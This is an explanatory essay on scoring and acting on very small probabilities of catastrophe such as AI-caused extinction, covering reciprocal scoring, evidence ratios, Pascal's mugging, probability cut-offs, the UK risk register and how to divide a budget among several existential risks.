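Scoring people only on the disasters that occur is worse than not scoring them at all. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains how this discredits even the most skilful forecasters. Imagine 1,000 possible disasters, each with a true chance of 1%, of which ten happen. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 90%. On the ten disasters alone, their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.98 and 0.01, so the second forecaster looks far better. On all 1,000 questions, the scores are 0.01 and 0.80. Journalists make the same mistake when they look back after a catastrophe to find who predicted it.

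### Three million trials without an accident

A record without any catastrophes puts an upper limit on the risk, but not a very low one. If an event has a chance p of happening in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Any rate for which this is below 5% fits the record poorly. Setting it equal to 5% gives a simple rule:

95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without the event, the upper limit on its probability is 1%. After 30,000 it is 0.01%, and a limit of one in a million takes three million trials. The same rule applies to a person's forecasts. If someone calls 1,000 separate events almost impossible and none of them happens, this shows that their forecasts of this kind are wrong less than about 0.3% of the time. A tournament that asked 1,000 new questions of this kind every year would need 3,000 years to lower the limit to one in a million.

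Having many forecasters doesn't shorten the wait. The XPT collected 163 answers about human extinction caused by AI by 2100, but they all concern the same event, so there will be only one outcome to score them against.

Researchers can check some long-run forecasts by asking about many countries at once. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. This is mild evidence that expertise can help in forecasting rare events decades away, depending on the subject. Researchers can't check forecasts of human extinction from AI in this way, because there is no similar set of parallel cases.

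### Rewarding forecasts of earlier events

One alternative to waiting until 2100 is to score people on earlier events that would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Karger and colleagues arrange such questions in a conditional tree, a diagram in which each answer leads to new estimates for the next question. In their invented example, forecasters first consider whether AI will be good at software engineering by 2030. They give a 45% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045 if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Further branches lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Starting the tree with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would be useless, because the chance of such growth is 15% either way.

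To compare possible questions before anyone knows the answers, they calculate an "evidence ratio". Let A be the early event and X the catastrophe:

evidence ratio = (gap between the average estimates of X with and without A) / (average spread of people's estimates within each case)

The formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Suppose forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 12% on average if A happens and 2% if it doesn't, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the standard deviation of their estimates is 4 points in one case and 1 in the other, the average standard deviation is 2.5 points and the ratio is 10/2.5, or 4.

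A good early event also has to be reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the estimated risk of a nuclear catastrophe, but Karger and colleagues suggest its chance is below one in 100,000, so forecasters would probably learn nothing from asking about it. Small naval clashes in the South China Sea are far more likely but barely change the long-run risk. The most useful questions are about events somewhere between these two.

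Many of the XPT's short-run questions failed this test. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future but disagreed strongly about the existential risks that the short-run questions were supposed to help predict. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, we can't use those events to tell which side is right about 2100.

An evidence ratio can also be high because forecasters share a mistake. It measures what they believe about the link between an early event and a catastrophe, and nobody can check that link. If everyone wrongly thinks that rapid growth makes a catastrophe much more likely, the gap in the numerator is large. If they also agree closely on the wrong figures, the denominator is small and the ratio is higher still. Someone who predicted growth perfectly could then gain a reputation for understanding AI risk while being wrong about it.

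### Rewarding predictions of other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions, can reward forecasters within days. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each team for predicting the other's median answer. Karger and colleagues trace the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will find prettiest.

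The method relies on an argument from game theory. If the teams can't communicate, and each expects the other to study the question carefully, the best way to predict the other team's answer is to work out the true one. Neither team can then gain by giving anything other than its honest best estimate. The organisers have to prevent collusion and lazy shortcuts, such as everyone writing 50%. They can check the method on questions that will soon have a real outcome. The researchers' earlier experiment showed that, on such questions, it produces forecasts about as accurate as rewarding accuracy directly does.

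The argument has a weak point when probabilities are very small. Suppose a forecaster has studied AI and concluded that the chance of extinction is one in a million, but expects the other team's median to be 0.4%. Reciprocal scoring rewards this forecaster for writing 0.4%, and it gives someone who believes 30% the same reason to write 0.4%. If everyone reasons this way, the answers will cluster around whatever figure people expect others to give, which will look like agreement. The XPT's published medians now provide such a figure. Karger and colleagues warn that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

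The XPT avoided part of this problem by also asking for people's own beliefs. LEAP had no such safeguard on one question, which asked for predicted vote shares but not probabilities. The checks against real outcomes show only that predicting other skilled people's answers works on ordinary questions, where those people are known to be good. Nobody has shown that they are good at telling one in a thousand from one in a million.

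The size of the reward also depends on how the organisers measure the gap between a prediction and the other team's median. On an ordinary percentage scale, someone who predicts one in a million when the median is 0.4% is off by less than half a percentage point and loses almost nothing. On a logarithmic scale, the same error is 3.6 orders of magnitude. Organisers who want people to think about small probabilities should therefore use the logarithmic scale.

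### Testing skill with small probabilities directly

Questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning, can test both forecasters and answer formats. Someone who says 1 in 3,000 when the true figure is 1 in 300,000 is two orders of magnitude too high. Scoring that answer doesn't require three million trials, because the true figure is already known from data on past deaths.

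The Forecasting Research Institute announced work of this kind in 2023. Morris describes two tests planned for top forecasters. One would check whether their judgements about tiny probabilities contradict each other. The other would use simulated worlds whose true probabilities the researchers know because they programmed them. The institute also planned to try asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. Atanasov's experiment on risks with known answers was still under way in September 2024.

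Such tests could correct a bias that averaging cannot remove. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people mostly ignore very small chances, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. Asking about extinction may therefore push the answers of all ten members of a panel upwards, which would raise the average too. If the same people also overestimate known risks by a factor of 100, organisers have some reason to suspect that their estimates for AI are too high as well.

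Pinsent suggested using such results to reanalyse the XPT, either by leaving out people who handle small probabilities badly or by giving more weight to those who handle them well. That would be worth doing, though skill with known risks may not carry over to AI. The test questions would also have to be unfamiliar, because someone who remembers the figure for lightning can answer correctly without being good at judging small probabilities.

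Checks for contradictions are easier to run, and they work on AI questions too. A person who gives 1% for extinction caused by AI and 0.1% for extinction from any cause has made a mistake, whatever the true risks are. Karger and colleagues consider these checks especially valuable for events with probabilities close to zero, where even careful people answer erratically. But a forecast can pass them and still be poor. Someone who answers zero to every question will never contradict themselves, and five superforecasters in the XPT gave zero for human extinction from any cause by 2100, which rules out even extinction by an asteroid.

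## Reporting and acting on a very small probability

With 8.2 billion people alive, a one in a million chance of human extinction means 8,200 expected deaths. A chance of 0.01% means 820,000, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% means 31 million. These figures are averages, and even at 0.38% the most likely number of deaths is zero.

Differences between very small probabilities matter for some decisions and not for others. Suppose a government will pay up to $1 million for each expected death it averts, and is considering measures that would each cut the risk by a tenth.

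| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Most the government should pay to remove a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | $820 million |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | $82 billion |
| 0.38% | 31 million | $3.1 trillion |

A $10 million programme for testing AI systems is worth funding at all three probabilities, so the government can fund it without deciding which probability is right. A $5 billion programme is worth funding at 0.01% or 0.38%, but not at one in a million. A slowdown in AI development that cost the economy $1 trillion would be justified only at 0.38%.

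Officials can also do the calculation backwards, starting from the cost:

break-even probability = cost / (value per life × people alive × share of the risk removed)

The break-even probability is about 1 in 82 million for the testing programme, 1 in 164,000 for the $5 billion programme and 0.12% for the slowdown. Officials then only have to judge whether the risk is above or below that figure. Critics who think such estimates should not guide policy at all would still object. The share of the risk removed is also a guess. If testing removes a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, its break-even probability rises to 1 in 820,000.

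*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes how the philosopher Petra Kosonen compared two ways a donor could use $10,000. A charity that distributes malaria nets would save about 2.5 lives with the money. For AI safety, Kosonen assumed that the risk of extinction within a century is 0.1% and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. The $10,000 would then lower the risk by one in ten billion, which saves 0.8 of a life on average if only people alive today count. The two gifts would save the same number of lives if the risk were about 0.3%. AI safety is slightly better at the superforecasters' 0.38%, but thirty times worse at 0.01%.

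Counting future generations favours AI safety, but the size of the risk can still determine which gift saves more lives. Kosonen expects 12 trillion more people if humanity lasts another 87,000 years. The gift to AI safety then saves 1,200 lives on average at a risk of 0.1%, but only 1.2 at a risk of one in a million, which is again fewer than malaria nets would save.

### Matthews, Alexander and 10⁻⁶⁷

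Dylan Matthews gave two figures for a donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the lower one has circulated in different versions. Scott Alexander gave it as 10⁻⁶⁶ in "Stop Adding Zeroes" and as 10⁻⁶⁷ a week later in "On Overconfidence". Matthews's arithmetic implies 10⁻⁶⁵, because he multiplied the figure by 10⁵² lives and got 10⁻¹³ of a life.

That equals the probability of Alexander's tornado story, so the story is as likely as the gift's success, not ten times as likely. This hardly weakens his objection.

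Kosonen's assumptions suggest a realistic figure. If the risk is 0.1%, $1,000 lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹¹. If the risk is one in a billion, the reduction is 10⁻¹⁷, the higher of Matthews's two possibilities and the one at which he called the donation brilliant. To get from 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁶⁵, a sceptic would also have to believe that money is 10⁴⁸ times less effective than Kosonen supposed.

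Matthews heard the argument about future lives at an effective altruism conference. According to the excerpt from his article in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), people commonly told him that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk outweighed global poverty. He replied that the same logic could defend almost anything. Alexander answered that the AI risk movement seldom relied on this argument, and that choosing a tiny probability for AI would not get rid of the argument anyway, since the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike is known fairly well and is far above 10⁻⁶⁶.

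Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding about which probability was small. At the conference, Nick Bostrom had said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, and some listeners took him to mean that a catastrophe was unlikely. In *AI and Effective Altruism*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bostrom explains that he meant the chance that any one audience member would save the world. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign. One volunteer almost never decides an election, but this doesn't make the result unimportant or the campaign useless. MIRI added that it considered a catastrophe likely if nobody acted, and that it would prioritize other research if it thought the danger very unlikely.

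Matthews now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong not to take AI seriously in 2015. He had assumed that mainstream institutions would have reacted if AI were going to be that important, and he now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had believed. His concession is about AI's importance and doesn't settle how much a single donor can achieve.

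### Pascal's mugging

Researchers at MIRI coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for reasoning in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff dominates a decision. In the version in Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger asks for a small sum and promises to use magic to give the victim a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in the seventh dimension. The victim gives this a probability of only 10⁻¹⁵, but the average gain is still 1,000 happy days, which is well worth the money. If the victim lowers the probability to 10⁻³⁰, the stranger can restore the same average gain by promising 10³³ days.

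The usual rule for decisions under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Someone who follows this rule and puts no limit on how valuable happy days can be has to pay.

MIRI rejects arguments of this kind. Its senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be something more likely and equally important to worry about. He added that even if humanity's work on AI safety has a serious chance of preventing a catastrophe, each extra dollar adds very little to that chance, as with any large undertaking. In his view, an argument for the work is Pascalian only when the whole effort has a tiny chance of success and people cite the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion.

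### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

One way to avoid the mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues for doing this however large the payoff. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714.

Supporters disagree about where to put the cut-off. Kosonen lists three proposals. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignored that risk. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself, but thinks others may choose a different cut-off, within reason.

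Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how finely people divide it up. A 5% risk of extinction over a century averages about 1 in 18 million per hour, so someone who applied Condorcet's cut-off to each hour separately would ignore the whole 5%. Similarly, if each car journey has a one in ten million chance of a fatal crash, Buffon's cut-off would make a seatbelt pointless on every journey, even though 50,000 journeys add up to a risk of about 0.5%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is sensible, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a huge payoff.

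Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing the mugger has a drawback. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one worth 100 years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%, and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, because it multiplies the payoff by ten and reduces the chance by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

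Anyone who compares such tickets must accept one of three unattractive positions:

- Recklessness means giving up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- Timidity means sometimes refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability.
- Non-transitivity means holding that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

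A cut-off leads to timidity. After 9,205 exchanges, the ticket's chance of working is just above 1 in 10,000. Someone who uses Buffon's cut-off values that ticket highly but gives the next one no value, although it offers ten times as many years and is almost exactly as likely to work.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness also has a drawback, because reckless people must prefer the slightest chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, nevertheless defends a position very close to recklessness because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his objections to the alternatives is that they can make decisions depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. For example, some people avoid recklessness by setting a ceiling on how good the world's history can be. The number of happy lives in ancient Egypt then affects how close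 the world is to that ceiling, and so whether a tiny chance of a huge benefit is worth taking today.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a different reason for ignoring some probabilities, which is that the evidence is often too coarse to determine them. Ignoring a probability is reasonable when every figure the evidence allows is negligible. But coarse evidence is a poor reason to round an AI risk down to zero if it allows anything from one in a million to 1%.

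### Which figures fall below the cut-offs

| Probability | Below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | Below 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | Below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, the median in ESPAI | No | No | No |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the XPT | No | No | No |
| 1 in a million | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 in 30 million, the public's median in the "1 in X" format | Yes | Yes | No |
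| 1 in 100,000, the difference made by $1 billion in Kosonen's example | Yes | No | No |
| 1 in 100 billion, the difference made by $1,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10⁻⁶⁵, Matthews's lower possibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians are all well above every cut-off, so none of these proposals justifies ignoring those estimates. About one XPT participant in eleven gave a figure low enough for Buffon or Condorcet to ignore. But even the lowest answer above zero, 1 in 100 billion, was 20,000 times Monton's cut-off.

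The public's answers are harder to classify because the median varied so much with the answer format. When people answered in percentages, the median was 2%, which none of the three cut-offs excludes. Another format gave a median of 1 in 30 million, which two of them exclude. A rule that depends on such an unstable number is not much use to a government consulting the public.

Cut-offs matter more when they are applied to the chance of making a difference. Kosonen considers this the best argument for dismissing work on existential risk because of small probabilities, but replies with an example in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores tiny probabilities, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits the Earth, although firing all the systems would probably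 have stopped it. Kosonen concludes that people should consider what they can achieve together.

A commenter on the summary of Kosonen's paper objected that a donor can't choose what everyone else does, so it is unclear why the group's chance should count rather than the donor's own. The group's chance may also be too small, since Kosonen's figure for $1 billion is above Condorcet's cut-off but only a tenth of Buffon's. A donor who multiplies probabilities by payoffs avoids the problem, because a thousand gifts of $1,000 are then worth a thousand times as much as one, but that donor is again vulnerable to the mugger.

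### Reporting a range

People who can't settle on a single number can report a range. A range may only describe how much a group disagrees, or how far an estimate moves when its inputs change. Philosophers also discuss imprecise credences, in which a person's own degree of belief is a range, such as 0.01% to 1%, with no best figure inside it. The usual rule for making decisions, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results, requires exact probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to that rule.

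One rule for acting on a range is to choose an option if it is better at every probability in the range. Someone whose range is 0.01% to 1% should then approve both the $10 million testing programme and the $5 billion programme, because both break even at probabilities below 0.01%. The $1 trillion slowdown breaks even at 0.12%, which is inside the range, so the rule does not settle whether to approve it.

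The common objection to a very wide range is that it can't be used to decide anything. If a person's range runs from one in a billion to 50%, it includes the testing programme's break-even probability of 1 in 82 million, so it doesn't show whether the programme is worth funding. The person has honestly reported their ignorance but still has to choose, and doing nothing means choosing not to fund it.

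They could adopt a rule for choosing a number from the range, but each option has drawbacks. If they act on the top or bottom of the range, they base policy on only the most alarming or most reassuring figure. Averaging gives them the single number they said they didn't have. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the average is 0.37%, which is enough to justify the slowdown. A range also doesn't protect anyone from the mugger if its lowest value is above zero, because the mugger can promise more until paying looks worthwhile even at that value.

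A range is therefore most useful when it is narrow enough to settle some decisions and the forecaster gives reasons for both ends. An official who is told "between 0.01% and 1%, near the bottom if developers can reliably detect deception and near the top if they can't" knows to find out next whether developers can do so, and can see that testing for deception is more useful than arguing about the middle of the range.

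### Bands in a national risk register

Governments often use fixed bands instead of letting each analyst choose a range. The 2025 edition of the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of major emergencies, places each danger on a grid according to the likelihood and severity of a reasonable worst-case scenario. The likelihood is for a five-year period, or a two-year period for deliberate attacks.

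| Likelihood score | Probability within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

The lowest band has no lower end, so officials don't have to decide whether a rare disaster has a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million. That is sensible for emergency planning, where they mainly need to know which hospitals, police forces and stockpiles to prepare. But like any reporting floor, it groups together probabilities that differ by several orders of magnitude.

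The government treats AI mainly as a long-term, or "chronic", risk outside this grid. If it placed extinction caused by AI on the grid, most of the estimates would fall in the same band. Assuming a constant yearly risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.02% over five years, and the XPT experts' 3% is just under 0.2%. Both would score 1, as would a probability of one in a billion. ESPAI's 5% over a century is 0.26% over five years and would score 2, though that estimate also covers disempowerment.

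The severity scale is also open-ended. Its highest category begins at about 1,000 deaths, so it would include both human extinction and a disaster eight million times smaller. A register for dangers that could kill billions would need more severity categories and more probability bands below 0.2%, each covering a factor of ten.

### Dividing a budget among several dangers

Even people who know all the probabilities may spend badly. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 people in the United States to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. Participants divided $100 million among three independent dangers. For each danger, they saw the probability of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would lower that probability. Their goal was to maximise the chance that none of the disasters happened.

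Humanity has to survive every danger, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances. Working on the worst danger can therefore help more, even if it raises the chance of surviving that danger by fewer percentage points. Suppose the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% makes the overall chance 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the second to 80% makes it 3.2% (4% × 80%).

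Elga and colleagues proved that the best allocation depends on one ratio for each danger:

current chance of survival / increase in that chance from spending the whole budget

Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the two dangers should share the money. For example, suppose the full budget would raise the chance of surviving one danger from 20% to 60%, or the chance of surviving another from 60% to 90%. The ratios are 20/40, or 0.5, and 60/30, or 2. Spending everything on the first danger gives a 60% × 60%, or 36%, chance of surviving both, while an even split gives 40% × 75%, or 30%.

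Participants spread their money too evenly. On a measure of evenness where equal thirds score 1.10, their allocations averaged 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations. They mostly gave more to dangers that money could reduce a lot, which was correct, but they gave too little to dangers with a low chance of survival.

The first experiment had 783 participants. In the second, 797 people saw the same problems described in terms of survival instead of disaster. Another 492 were also told how many times the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. Neither change improved the allocations. The extra number seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check question, compared with about 34% in the other groups.

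The participants were members of the public spending imaginary money, and policymakers might do better. The researchers also assumed that the last dollar spent on a danger does as much good as the first. Usually the best projects get funded first, so later dollars do less good, which is a good reason to spread money around. Participants may have been applying a habit that works well elsewhere.

The main mistake also matters little when every danger is small. The survival chances in the experiments ranged from 1% to 99%, but superforecasters put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction by 2100 at 99.62% for AI and 99.93% for nuclear war. Dividing by one of these instead of the other changes the ratio by only 0.3%. The comparison then depends on how many percentage points the money takes off each risk, which depends heavily on the risk's initial size.

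Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. When people disagree about the size of a risk, the labels can show the effect under more than one estimate. Suppose the full budget would remove a tenth of either risk, half of it would remove a twentieth, and the risk from nuclear war is 0.07%.

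| Allocation | Expected deaths averted if the AI risk is 0.38% | If it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on AI | 3.1 million | 820 |
| Half on each | 1.8 million | 287,000 |
| Everything on nuclear war | 574,000 | 574,000 |

The even split is never the best choice, but it avoids the worst result in each column. Someone who only wants to avert the most deaths on average should spend everything on AI if they think the 0.38% column has more than about an 18% chance of being right, and everything on nuclear war otherwise.
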